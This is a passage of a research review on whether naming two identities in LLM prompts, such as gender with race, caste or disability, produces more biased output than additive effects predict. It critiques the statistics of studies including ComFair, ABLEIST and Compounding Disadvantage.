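With shuffled labels, the common criterion produced false alarms in every dataset. Replacing the null almost eliminated them, so the null was the cause. But the repaired criterion still detected only about a third of the planted interactions, because of the geometry above. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of 0.4 standard deviations along a pair's combined shift, the repaired criterion detected 43% of them, slightly more than the additive screen's 38%. When they planted interactions of the same size at a right angle to the shift, it detected none and the screen detected 53%. With many traits, interactions will usually be nearly at right angles to the shift, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

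The false-alarm result looks solid to me, since it follows from the proposition and is very large. The gap between 32% and 84% probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the planted pattern was copied from interactions that ADDIS itself had flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test realistic but not a fair comparison. In another test, they planted interactions in five randomly chosen pairs and rounded the answers to a questionnaire's scale. At one standard deviation, the screen found 29.5% of the interactions and the repaired criterion found 5.2%. At two, the figures were 78.1% and 69.2%.

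The common criterion is also a weak baseline. A separate regression for each questionnaire item, with an interaction term and error estimates that allow for uneven noise, found 75.6% of the interactions, compared with 84.4% for ADDIS, with almost the same precision. When an interaction was confined to one questionnaire item, the regression found 97.1% and ADDIS only 53.1%, because averaging over many items dilutes a change in one. But about half of the interactions the regression flagged in that test were false positives. For stories, this suggests that a distance measured over many traits could miss a single vivid stereotype, and that a researcher with a specific stereotype in mind should test for it directly.

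Most published comparisons of one and two identities use the criterion in the table's first two rows or a similar one. Their finding that a pair scores worse than either identity alone may well be true, but it doesn't show an interaction. On the real answers of 13 open models, ADDIS flagged only 3% of subgroups on average.

### Additive on which scale?

Whether two effects add depends on the units of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal steps in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. The same drives therefore show an interaction when analyzed as travel times but not when analyzed as speeds.

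In the lung cancer data, even the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos alone by about 6.1, so both together would give about 53 times the baseline risk if the effects multiplied. The observed risk was 41 times the baseline, so the interaction is negative in ratios, although it is positive in percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, so reporting that an interaction exists on some scale means little.

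This is a particular concern with language models because they use a nonlinear function to turn internal scores into word probabilities. Suppose that "woman" and "Black" each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of the stereotype (the logarithm of the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't), raising its probability from the neutral 10% to 16% and 18% respectively, as in the invented table. If the two amounts add, the probability for the pair is 27.3%. That is 3.3 points above the additive prediction of 24%, even though there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. This example is simplified, since a story contains many words, but interactions of a few percentage points may come only from the nonlinear function.

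Interactions that cross over remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Wagenmakers and colleagues, building on a 1978 paper by Geoffrey Loftus, call these interactions nonremovable. Suppose that naming "Black" raises a stereotype from 10% to 16% when no gender is named but lowers it from 18% to 14% for a woman. The interaction remains because no such rescaling can turn a rise into a fall. The −2 in the original table is removable, since stretching the scale between 18 and 22 would remove it.

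More data does not solve the problem. According to the genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any nonlinear rescaling of an additive outcome creates interactions that a large enough sample will detect. Stories take little effort to generate, so a study can easily become large enough to find interactions that come only from its choice of scale.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend always reporting the additive scale in public health, because it shows how many more people are affected. If asbestos could be removed from only some homes, starting with smokers' homes would save more lives, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by more among non-smokers. The same argument applies to generated text when the question is how many stereotyped stories readers will see. It is weaker when the question is how the model combines identities internally, because percentages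 measure that only indirectly.

### Rounding, ceilings and missing prompts

Questionnaire answers and many LLM judges' scores are whole numbers, and rounding alone can create an interaction. In Rahul and colleagues' example, a model's hidden score for an item is 2.2, each of two identities adds 0.2, and answers change from 2 to 3 at 2.5. Either identity alone brings the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both together bring it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The two effects simply add in the hidden score, but in the answers neither identity has an effect alone and the two together add one point.

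This affects their own test. On 150 datasets with additive hidden scores and rounded answers, ADDIS flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, four times its target. That figure excludes pairs where rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction, about three per dataset on average. The rate rises to 40% if every flag counts as false, as a literal reading of the study's pre-registered plan requires. The other published methods they tried did worse, with false flags in at least 73% of datasets even when those pairs are excluded.

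Rahul and colleagues also ran a control that kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, and the rate of false flags fell to 4.7%. So the test was working properly, and the interactions it had flagged exist in the rounded answers but not in the scores behind them. The researchers recommend confirming any single flagged pair with a statistical model designed for ordered categories.

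Ceilings and floors cause a similar distortion. If a stereotype appears in 70% of neutral stories, 90% of stories with one identity and 85% with the other, the additive prediction for the pair is 105%. The rate for the pair cannot exceed 100%, so the interaction has to be negative whatever the model does. If toxicity scores are near zero for all four prompts, the interaction is also near zero, but only because the measure picked up nothing.

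In simulations by Šimkovic and Träuble (2019, *Robustness of statistical methods*), scores bunched near a limit of the scale hid both separate effects and interactions in two-by-two designs. The standard *F*-test also misidentified interactions several times, with or without bunching. Transforming the scores first generally helped if the transformation suited the kind of limit. Researchers should therefore choose a task on which neutral stories score in the middle of the scale.

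A missing prompt is a worse problem, because no transformation can replace it. In the invented table, the figures are 16 and 18 for the single identities and 22 for the pair. Without the neutral prompt, the interaction is known only as $N - 12$, where $N$ is the missing neutral figure. It is −2 if $N$ is 10 and +2 if $N$ is 14, and the other three results don't show which is right. The interaction is also undetermined if one of the single-identity prompts is missing. For example, a study that compares "a woman" with "a Black woman" measures the effect of adding "Black" to "a woman", but it doesn't show whether adding "Black" to "a person" would have the same effect.

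Large designs also leave some pairs untested. The six attributes in Rahul and colleagues' personas form 971 pairs of values. They gave each persona only a religion in which its caste occurs, so most of the 186 pairs of caste and religion were empty, and they excluded all 186. Another 47 pairs, of caste and class, had fewer than 50 personas each, too few to test. To cover one of these 47, they used the two-by-two design. They wrote four versions of each persona, differing only in caste (Brahmin or Dalit) and class (rich or poor working class), and computed the interaction within each set of four.

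## Does inserting a second identity into the same prompt make the writing more biased?

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a second identity by inserting a word for it into prompts that already name one, then comparing what a model writes before and after. Its benchmark, ComFair, links 479,066 edited test items to their originals. In the main writing task, the effect depended on the word inserted. Adding "White" to article openings about gender raised an LLM judge's bias score in all ten models tested, while "Black" raised it in six and lowered it in four.

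### How ComFair adds an identity

In the writing task, called Continuation, the model being tested continues the beginning of a short article. The openings are based on HolisticBias, an existing collection of short texts that mention demographic groups. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, turned each text into an opening "that could elicit a stereotypically biased continuation". These openings push the model being tested towards a stereotype, unlike the neutral request for a story about someone starting a new job. The test measures how a second identity changes the model's response.

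GPT-5.2 then inserted the second identity directly before a noun for a person or group, with instructions to change nothing else. For example, "the female employee" becomes "the older female employee". It also rejected impossible items, such as "the child female employee". Two experts checked a random 10% of the remaining items and passed 93.5%. If the rest are similar, about 31,000 items in the benchmark have a flaw such as unnatural phrasing or a change of meaning.

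The ten models were two versions each of DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Claude Sonnet, plus Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026. Each model continued each opening once, at temperature zero.

GPT-5.2 also judged the texts, scoring each for bias from 0 to 99. Scores below 40 meant neutral and balanced text, 40 to 79 meant subtle bias, and 80 or more meant open prejudice. The method follows *CEB* (2024), a benchmark in which GPT-4 scored texts about one identity at a time.

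### What each word did to the score

Inserting "White" produced increases from 1.04 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11.43 in Qwen3-8B. Inserting "Black" produced changes from −9.19 points in Gemini 3 Flash to +4.54 in Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also inserted a gender into openings about race. "Male" raised the score in nine models, by up to 8.84 points, and lowered it by 2.46 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Female" raised it in seven models and lowered it in three, with changes between −3.20 and +3.48.

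People then scored the continuations, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored them again. The table shows how many models' scores rose and the average change across models. The DeepSeek column covers only the six models with published figures.

| Inserted word | GPT-5.2 | Human raters | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "White", gender openings | 10 of 10, +6.6 | 10 of 10, +5.3 | 6 of 6, +5.0 |
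| "Black", gender openings | 6 of 10, +0.4 | 5 of 10, −0.2 | 0 of 6, −3.5 |
| "Male", race openings | 9 of 10, +3.5 | 8 of 10, +2.7 | 5 of 6, +3.4 |
| "Female", race openings | 7 of 10, +1.3 | 10 of 10, +2.9 | 3 of 6, +0.3 |

The increase for "White" is the only result on which all three scorers agree completely. Both the GPT-5.2 judge and the human raters also scored "White" higher than "Black" in every model. If both words were inserted into largely the same openings, as the construction suggests, adding a racial label can't by itself explain the gap. The gap may arise because texts usually leave whiteness unstated, so mentioning it makes race a topic.

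The scoring instructions refer only to "a specific social group" and count content that favours a group as well as content that discriminates against one. A higher score therefore doesn't show which group the text is biased against, or even that it is biased against one. For example, a higher score for openings about White women could reflect a stronger stereotype about women, a new one about White women in particular, or text that portrays White women as better than others.

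### Do other raters agree with the judge?

Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of the change in 35 of 40 cases (ten models and four inserted words). But GPT-5.2 reported an increase in 32 of the 40, so a rater who called every change an increase would have agreed almost as often. For individual words, the human scores confirm the result for "White" but not the finding that "male" raises the score more than "female" does.

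Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings matched GPT-5.2's on the direction of the change in bias in 32 of 40 cases. When "Black" was added, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the text less biased for all six published models, while GPT-5.2 rated it more biased for four of them. For those four, the direction of the effect depends on the judge.

The published figures for the second judge are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that it confirmed 27 of GPT-5.2's 32 increases, which means it reversed five. But the figures for the six models already contain eight reversals, so either the breakdown or some of the figures must be wrong.

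Other work gives reasons not to rely on one judge. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, typos and informal spelling changed about 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but up to 12.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), adding a single example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt shifted its scores for unrelated answers. ComFair's judge used the same instructions before and after each insertion, which partly protects the comparison. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. In one of *CEB*'s human checks, GPT-4 gave an average score of 22.2 to texts that volunteers gave 11.8, a gap almost as large as the biggest change in ComFair.

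### How much of the change is noise?

Zhang and colleagues also report the average size of the increases, which they call aggravation, and of the decreases, which they call masking. When they inserted "White" into prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, the average increase was 11.17 points and the average decrease was 13.89. Both figures would be large even if the word had no effect, so they are not evidence that it has strong effects in both directions.

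A one-word change early in a prompt can send the writing in a different direction for reasons unrelated to identity. Temperature zero doesn't prevent this, because it makes a model repeat itself only when the prompt is the same, and even then commercial services can vary slightly. The judge's scores also vary. Some pairs will therefore go up and others down by chance, and averaging only the ones that went up will always give a positive number. If the changes were pure noise, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

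$$E[\text{change} \mid \text{change} > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma,$$

and the average decrease would be the same size. A standard deviation of 14 points would produce average increases and decreases of about 11 points each, close to many of those reported. Separating the effect of the word from noise would require a second run of the unedited opening, or an edit that doesn't involve identity. ComFair's writing tasks have neither.

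Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, edited prompts in 17 ways, such as adding one identity or several, and counted a fault whenever the tone or sentiment of the response changed. For Llama 3, the edit with the most changes in tone only reordered the details, for example by moving "30 years old" from before "African American software engineer" to after it. Both versions named the same identities, so most of the faults counted for the other edits could also have come from noise or a general sensitivity to wording.

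The average change over all pairs is a better guide than the separate averages because random variation tends to cancel out. How well it cancels depends on the number of texts, which Zhang and colleagues don't state, but we can infer it from the decimals if we assume the judge gives whole-number scores. An average over 24 texts must then be a multiple of 1/24, and all ten averages for "male" fit this (37.96, for example, is 911/24). All ten averages for "female" fit 35 texts. With the help of the human scores, the same reasoning gives about 65 texts for "White" and 69 for "Black". The results for each model therefore probably come from fewer than 200 of ComFair's 39,795 edited openings for Continuation.

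With a standard deviation of 14 points, the margin of error for one model would be about 3.4 points for "White" and 5.6 for "male". Seven of the ten increases for "White" exceed the margin, but only two of the changes for "male" do, and none for "female". All ten models also seem to have continued the same few dozen openings, so their agreement on "White" is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent tests would be. A few openings that happen to prompt negative text when they mention White women could raise every model's score.

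### The same edit in a conversation

ComFair's other writing task, Conversation, asks the model to write another person's reply to a snippet of dialogue designed to draw out a stereotype. In this task, adding "White" no longer had a consistent effect. It raised the judge's bias score in six models and lowered it in four, with an average change of −0.1 points. "Black" lowered the score by 0.3 on average, while "male" raised it by 0.4 and "female" lowered it by 0.5. Human raters gave higher scores overall, but their scores didn't consistently increase with "White" either, and they rated the replies as less biased with "Black" in nine of the ten models.

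Part of the reason may be that the replies were mild to begin with. The judge's averages for the originals were between 3.8 and 10.9, compared with 10.6 to 37.5 in Continuation. A model can object to a stereotype when replying to it, but may tend to keep to an article's line when it has to continue the article.

The instructions for the two tasks also differ in a way that can affect the score. In Continuation, the model has to repeat the given sentences at the start of its answer, while in Conversation it returns only its reply. Unless Zhang and colleagues removed this repeated opening before scoring, the judge scored it, including the word "White", along with the model's own writing. A biased-sounding opening would then raise the score even if the model's own text was unchanged. Scoring the openings on their own would take little work and would show how much of the increase comes from them.

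### Spotting stereotypes and answering questions

The other two tasks involve no free writing. In Recognition, the model decides whether a sentence reflects a stereotype. In Selection, it reads about two people and answers a question about them. The inserted word applies to both people, so it shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, a woman is good at science and wants to major in mathematics, while a man wants to leave computer science for film. A model correctly answered that the woman wanted to major in a STEM subject, but answered that the man did when both were described as Asian.

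Both tasks are scored with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In Recognition, inserting "Black" into gender items raised F1 in nine models and left one unchanged, and inserting "female" into race items raised it in all ten. "White" and "male" had mixed effects. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 rose by 0.170 with "Black" and fell by 0.118 with "White".

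Models may score higher when a prompt names a marginalised group because they call more sentences stereotypes, not because they detect stereotypes better. Qwen3-8B scored 0.891 on gender items with or without either racial label, and none of its answers changed. A model that called every sentence a stereotype would produce the same result if about 80% of the sentences were stereotypes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat rose from 0.855 to 0.891 when either label was added.

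The net change also combines changes in both directions. When "Black" was added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the questions it had originally answered correctly wrong, and 44% of those it had originally answered incorrectly right. As in the writing tasks, some of this is probably noise, since a model that is close to undecided will change its answer after almost any edit.

In Selection, most models were already close to a perfect score, and no change in the main results was larger than 0.027. This is also the only task in which Zhang and colleagues tested a placebo word, "standing", which has nothing to do with demographics. Across five models, "standing" changed F1 by −0.008 on average, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". They conclude that inserting an extra word doesn't by itself explain the effects of the identity words.

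This comparison shows GPT-5-mini gaining 0.201 from "Black", but the model's F1 on gender items in the main Selection results was already 0.988, so it could gain at most 0.012. Either the placebo test used different, harder items, or one set of figures is wrong. In any case, we can infer little from it about Continuation, where an extra adjective can influence up to 2,048 tokens of text. A suitable placebo for that task would be a word such as "local" in the same position as "White".

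### Model rankings and longer lists of identities

People often use fairness benchmarks to rank models, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether adding a second identity changes the ranking. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They report that rankings "often become unstable", and that in several settings they become even less stable with three or more identities.

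In the published scores for gender openings in Continuation, the ranking of models changes little when "White" or "Black" is added. The original ranking has a correlation of about 0.92 with the "White" ranking and about 0.89 with the "Black" ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest bias score and Qwen3-8B the highest in all three. Any serious instability in the rankings must come from other combinations or tasks.

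Most of ComFair's items name three or more identities, including 24,983 of the Continuation openings. The study reports no bias scores for these, only the effect on rankings, so it doesn't show whether a third identity makes the writing more biased than a second one does.

### Why ComFair can't measure an interaction

For each opening about women, ComFair has a version about White women, but none that mentions White people without specifying gender and none that names no group. The openings about race can't serve as the missing versions because they come from different source texts. In the notation of the four-prompt design, ComFair has $A$ and $AB$ but not $B$ or $N$, so the interaction is unknown.

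Adding "White" to the gender openings raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 11.43 points, from 34.08 to 45.51, which is amplification compared with the gender identity alone. If "White" would also add 11.43 points to a neutral opening, the interaction is zero, and the word raises this model's scores wherever it appears. If it would add only 3 points, the interaction is +8.43. If it would add 15, the interaction is −3.57, and the pair shows dilution compared with the additive prediction. ComFair's data are compatible with all three, and they don't show whether the pair also scores higher than "White" alone.

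Zhang and colleagues mostly stay within this limit, describing ComFair as a test of how sensitive benchmark results are to an added identity. They go beyond it when they take the changes in ranking to suggest that fairness "is not simply compositional across attributes". Rankings can change even if the identities' effects are additive within each model, with no interaction between them. If "White" always added 1 point to one model's score and 11 to another's, whatever else the prompt mentioned, the two models could swap places.

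The same method could easily produce the missing versions. GPT-5.2 could delete the gender word from each opening to make a neutral version, then insert "White" into that one to make a second, and the judge could score both.

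## Does a second marginalised identity worsen generated stories, explanations and hiring talk?

ComFair tested short insertions into article openings and dialogue. Four other studies asked models to write longer pieces about a described person, and in each study at least one combination of identities had worse results than one of its identities alone. None of the four shows a pair with reliably worse results than adding the two identities' separate effects would predict. Only one publishes enough figures to calculate that prediction for a range of pairs. In that study, some pairs did slightly better than predicted and others slightly worse, and all of these differences could be due to chance.

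### Hiring conversations about disabled candidates

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a recruitment tool and present their reasoning as a conversation between two hiring managers. Each candidate profile gave a gender-neutral name (Kiran or Jay), an age of 35 and five years' experience as a schoolteacher or software developer. Most profiles also listed a disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), and some added a gender, a nationality or a caste. Caste is a hereditary ranking that still affects who gets hired in India. Brahmins have historically held positions of authority, while Dalits were confined to stigmatised work. Each model wrote five conversations for each of the 47 profiles in each job, 2,820 in total.

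An LLM judge, a version of GPT-5, marked each conversation for eight harms. Five are specific to disability, such as infantilisation (doubting the candidate's independence) and technoableism (treating technology as the cure for a disability). The other three can apply to any marginalised identity:

- Tokenism values a candidate mainly for helping the employer meet diversity goals.
- Inspiration porn, a term from disability activism, is admiration for someone merely because of their identity or the hardship that comes with it.
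- Superhumanisation credits someone with extraordinary skill or resilience because of their identity, like the autistic developer who "writes bug-free code" in one of Gemini's conversations.

The judge's labels matched expert labels fairly well, scoring between 0.78 and 0.88 on a held-out set, where 1 is perfect agreement. Standard toxicity tools, by contrast, flagged nothing.

When the prompt named a disability, at least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about the candidate, compared with 43.3% for the neutral profile. The neutral figure partly reflects the prompt, which listed the candidate's disability as "none". The imagined managers sometimes remarked that this would save money on accommodations.

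Adding a gender or a caste to a prompt that named a disability changed the five disability-specific scores by less than 7% in either direction. Phutane and colleagues report that these scores were already close to 100%, which left a second identity no room to raise them. This fits technoableism, which averaged 92% over all conversations. But infantilisation averaged only 71%, and 34% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could have risen.

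The other three harms, tokenism, inspiration porn and superhumanisation, changed more. They rose by between 10% and 51% over disability alone when the candidate was also Dalit and either a woman or transgender, but by only 6% on average for dominant identities (men and Brahmins). Adding "man" and "Brahmin" also makes the list of identities longer, so its length can't explain the larger rise. However, these figures compare one identity with three, so they don't isolate the effect of adding a second.

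### Two identities or three?

The published figures for two identities are less clear. This table gives the change from the score for disability alone. The "sum" column shows the change that gender and caste would produce together if their separate effects added up.

| Harm | Gender added | Caste added | Sum | Both added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenism | +23.8% | +41.9% | +65.7% | +51.0% |
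| Inspiration porn | +4.1% | −3.1% | +1.0% | +50.6% |
| Superhumanisation | +8.4% | +20.0% | +28.4% | +9.6% |

Some of these numbers conflict with others in the same study. With both identities added, superhumanisation is 9.6% above its level for disability alone and, in another comparison, 37.0% above its level for disability plus caste. Unless the groups differ between the comparisons, the level for disability plus caste must be 20% below the level for disability alone. The most likely explanation for the conflict is a missing minus sign.

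For inspiration porn, the figures for adding gender or caste alone appear to average marginalised and dominant identities, while the "both" column covers marginalised ones only. The study defines "gender" here as woman or transgender and "caste" as Dalit. But no whole number of the 180 conversations about disabled Dalit candidates would give the reported 3.1% fall for caste, whereas 157 of the 360 conversations about disabled Dalits and disabled Brahmins together would. The 4.1% rise for gender likewise fits only if the group includes men.

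The most striking result in the table, for inspiration porn, may overstate how much gender and caste interact. Adding either one alone leaves inspiration porn almost unchanged, while adding both raises it by half, compared with a predicted rise of 1%. If the single additions include men and Brahmins, that prediction is probably too low, and we can't tell how much of the gap would remain.

The results for individual models, which average the three harms, have the same problem. Adding a gender to disability left the score unchanged or lower in four of the six models, and so did adding a caste. Adding both raised it in all six, by between 15% and 53%. But the figures for two identities again make sense only if they include men and Brahmins, so they don't isolate the effect of a *marginalised* second identity.

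Tokenism provides the best evidence about pairs of identities. Adding either gender or caste to disability increased it, which is amplification compared with disability alone, and disabled Dalit candidates met with more of it than disabled Brahmins did. Adding both gender and caste increased tokenism by less than the sum of the separate increases, which is dilution compared with the additive prediction. Part of the shortfall may arise because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The published percentages imply that tokenism appeared in about 58% of conversations when the form named only a disability, so the predicted rise would have taken it to about 97%.

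### Which baselines the hiring study has

That calculation is possible for gender and caste because every profile includes a disability, and the profiles cover all four combinations of the other two identities: neither, gender only, caste only and both. A prediction for disability paired with another identity needs a different set of profiles, including some without a disability.

The list of profiles includes four candidates without a disability, two with a caste and two with a nationality. Together with the neutral and disability-only profiles, they complete the two-by-two designs for disability with caste and disability with nationality. The prompts that name a caste also mention India, so any effect of the caste label includes the effect of that setting. The prediction still works if we treat "Dalit candidate in India" as a single cue.

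Phutane and colleagues don't use these profiles in their published comparisons between groups, so the prediction for disability and caste can be made from their data but not from their tables. Neither source allows the prediction for disability and gender, because every profile that describes a woman, a man or a transgender person also names a disability. Phutane and colleagues conclude that harms are "not simply additive but compounded". Their results support the claim that some harms are compounded, but they didn't test whether the harms are simply additive.

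### Simpler explanations for some students

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, examined the reading level of explanations, which a user might never notice. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5) to explain mathematics and science problems to students described in 100 Indian and 100 American profiles. A typical Indian profile describes a low-income man from the "General" caste category who went to an English-medium school and attends an elite engineering college in a big city. The main experiment averaged the scores from three standard readability formulas to give each explanation a US school grade.

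The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades. High-income students got more complex explanations than low-income students in all four models. Disabled students usually got simpler explanations than non-disabled students, although GPT-OSS-20B gave them more complex ones for Indian profiles. Caste and race mostly had no significant effect on their own.

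The concern with simpler explanations is that the model infers ability from an identity label. Simplicity is not a stereotype in itself, and it may even make an explanation better. Readability formulas are also a rough measure of mathematical writing, since they count features such as syllables and sentence length but don't measure how difficult the reasoning is.

Gupta and colleagues report that the effects "compound non-additively", by which they mean that several disadvantages together produce a larger gap than any single one predicts. They also report that the variance in reading levels rises from 3.77 to 5.31 as they add gender, income, caste and college to the profile. But purely additive effects would also widen the gap and increase the variance.

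Their appendix allows a better test. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 3,444 explanations for Indian students, covering combinations of gender, college, income, caste and disability. The published averages cover several pairs of these attributes, so we can calculate the additive prediction. Here the comparison is with the more privileged group (high income, no disability, the General caste category or an elite college) instead of a neutral prompt.

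High-income students without a disability got explanations at grade 11.33. Low income alone lowered this to 10.65, and disability alone lowered it to 10.70. If the two effects simply added up, low-income students with a disability would get explanations at grade 10.02 (10.65 + 10.70 − 11.33). The observed level was 9.87, which is simpler than for either identity alone and 0.15 grades below the additive prediction.

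The next table repeats this for four other pairs. Scheduled Castes (which include most Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes are official Indian categories for disadvantaged groups. A negative interaction means the explanations were simpler than predicted.

| Pair | Additive prediction | Observed | Interaction | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, disability | 10.02 | 9.87 | −0.15 | ±0.34 |
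| Scheduled Tribe, disability | 10.44 | 10.12 | −0.32 | ±0.47 |
| Scheduled Caste, disability | 10.09 | 10.29 | +0.20 | ±0.41 |
| Other Backward Class, disability | 10.47 | 10.53 | +0.06 | ±0.39 |
| State college, low income | 9.96 | 10.11 | +0.15 | about ±0.55 |

Two pairs fall below the prediction and three above it, and every interaction is smaller than its margin of error. The margins assume that the explanations are independent, which is only roughly true if many of them concern the same problems.

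The Scheduled Tribe result is a large gap that could easily be mistaken for an interaction. Gupta and colleagues single these students out because explanations for those with a disability were 1.06 grades simpler than for those without one, the largest gap of any caste category, compared with 0.74 in the General category. The two gaps differ by the 0.32 shown in the table, which is well within chance. This difference also arises partly because Scheduled Tribe students without a disability got slightly more complex explanations than General students without one.

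The data fit a model in which each disadvantage lowers the explanation's reading level by its own fixed amount, regardless of the rest of the profile, but they don't rule out interactions of about a third of a grade. The harm to a poor, disabled student is the same either way, since their explanation is about a grade and a half simpler than the one for a rich student without a disability.

### When a second identity makes the text more positive

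An older experiment got a partly opposite result for disability. Li, Kamaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small version of Llama 3 for first-person descriptions and for stories of five or six sentences. The prompts combined 41 disability labels, five genders and four social classes in every possible way, so a story could be about "a blind person", "a woman", "a blind woman" or "a blind lower-class woman". The researchers scored the texts with VADER and with a regard classifier. These are the average VADER scores, where higher means more positive:

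| Identities named | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Class | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Disability | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Disability and gender | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Disability and class | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

In all three models, text generated for a disability and a gender together was more positive than text for the disability alone but more negative than text for the gender alone. Whether adding a second identity makes the text worse therefore depends on which identity is the starting point. Text for disability with class scored lower than text for either alone in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, though only by about 0.02 in GPT-3.5.

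The two measures also sometimes conflict. When prompts to Llama 3 named a social class as well as a disability, VADER scores fell, indicating more negative sentiment, but the share of texts with negative regard also fell, from 19.5% to 16.2%.

These averages are weak evidence about the effect of adding a second *marginalised* identity, because they pool upper-class with lower-class people and men with transgender women. Some of the single-identity baselines are also tiny, since each model wrote just ten texts that named only a gender and eight that named only a class.

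The design tests each identity alone but has no prompt about simply "a person", so the interaction depends on a neutral score that was not measured. For disability and class in Llama 3, the interaction equals that score minus 0.75. All six pairs in the table would be more negative than their additive predictions if neutral stories scored 0.7, but none would be if neutral stories scored 0.9, which is about what stories that named only a gender scored.

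Li and colleagues also note that the lowest score among the combinations was below the lowest score for any disability alone. That would probably happen even if the extra labels had no effect, because each model wrote 1,640 texts that named all three identities and only 82 that named just a disability, and the lowest score in a larger set is usually lower.

The contrast with the hiring conversations may come largely from the different measures. A story about a blind woman who triumphs over every obstacle gets a high VADER score, while ABLEIST might count it as inspiration porn. Li and colleagues raise this possibility. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) found a similar problem with gender. In OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, text about men was slightly more positive than text about women, but from GPT-4 onwards text about women was clearly more positive.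 They interpret the shift as overcorrection because the later models' text about men also covered a wider range of topics.

### A younger woman and an older man

*Neutral Is Not Unbiased* (Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni, 2025) tested gender and age with 100 short scenarios in which two people shared work, such as running a hairdressing salon. The neutral version used names that are about equally common for men and women, such as Avery and Sage. A second version made the first person a woman and the second a man, and a third made them a younger woman and an older man. Further versions swapped the names or the identities. Five models then answered questions about each scenario, including which Hollywood actors should play the two characters.

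Two reviewers rated the answers for the first 20 scenarios on 34 items, from 1 (least biased) to 5 (most biased). The table shows how far the average rating rose above the neutral version's.

| Reviewer | Gender named | Gender and age named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +0.095 | +0.135 |
| Second | +0.125 | +0.299 |

Both reviewers rated the text as more biased with two cues than with gender alone, but for the first reviewer the second cue added only 0.04 points. The reviewers agreed on whether a rating had gone up or down in 55% of cases, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

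No version names age without gender, so we can't tell whether "younger" and "older" would have raised the ratings just as much for two people of unstated gender. A model that described every older character as experienced and every younger one as energetic could produce this result without any interaction between age and gender. The ratings also cover only the conventional pairing of an older man with a younger woman. The reverse pairing might have produced a smaller or larger increase.

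The researchers also counted positive adjectives across all 100 scenarios. Their averages don't support their conclusion that layered identities magnify the disparity between the characters. Averaged over the five models, the second character already received about 0.13 more positive adjectives per answer than the first in the neutral version. The gap was about 0.12 with gender named and 0.13 with both gender and age named. Adding age to gender widened the gap in four models and narrowed it in Mistral. The positive adjective counts therefore hardly reflect what the reviewers noticed about the younger woman and the older man.

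### Second identities that the model brings up itself

Wyer and colleagues collected 450,000 completions from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, using openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so". Each prompt named only women, men or people, so a second identity, such as a race or a religion, appeared only if the model introduced it. They argue that completions that introduce a second identity are stronger evidence of bias than completions of prompts that name both, because the model makes the connection unprompted.

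When a model mentions a second identity that the prompt did not name, that is good evidence that it associates the two identities, but poor evidence that the second identity makes the text worse. The model may mention race mostly when it is already writing about discrimination. Its completions about Black women would then contain more stereotypes and hostile claims than its completions about women in general because of the topic, even if the word "Black" had no effect on what followed. A prompt that begins "Black women can" avoids this problem because the researcher decides which texts mention race.

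Wyer and colleagues detected stereotypes with a model that estimates whether a text implies a given statement, for example that someone is less credible or knowledgeable. They report that the model's scores for their texts bunch at one end of the scale, so it can't reliably show how much a second identity adds to the stereotyping. They treat the scores only as supporting evidence.

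## Does a pair bring out themes that neither identity brings out alone?

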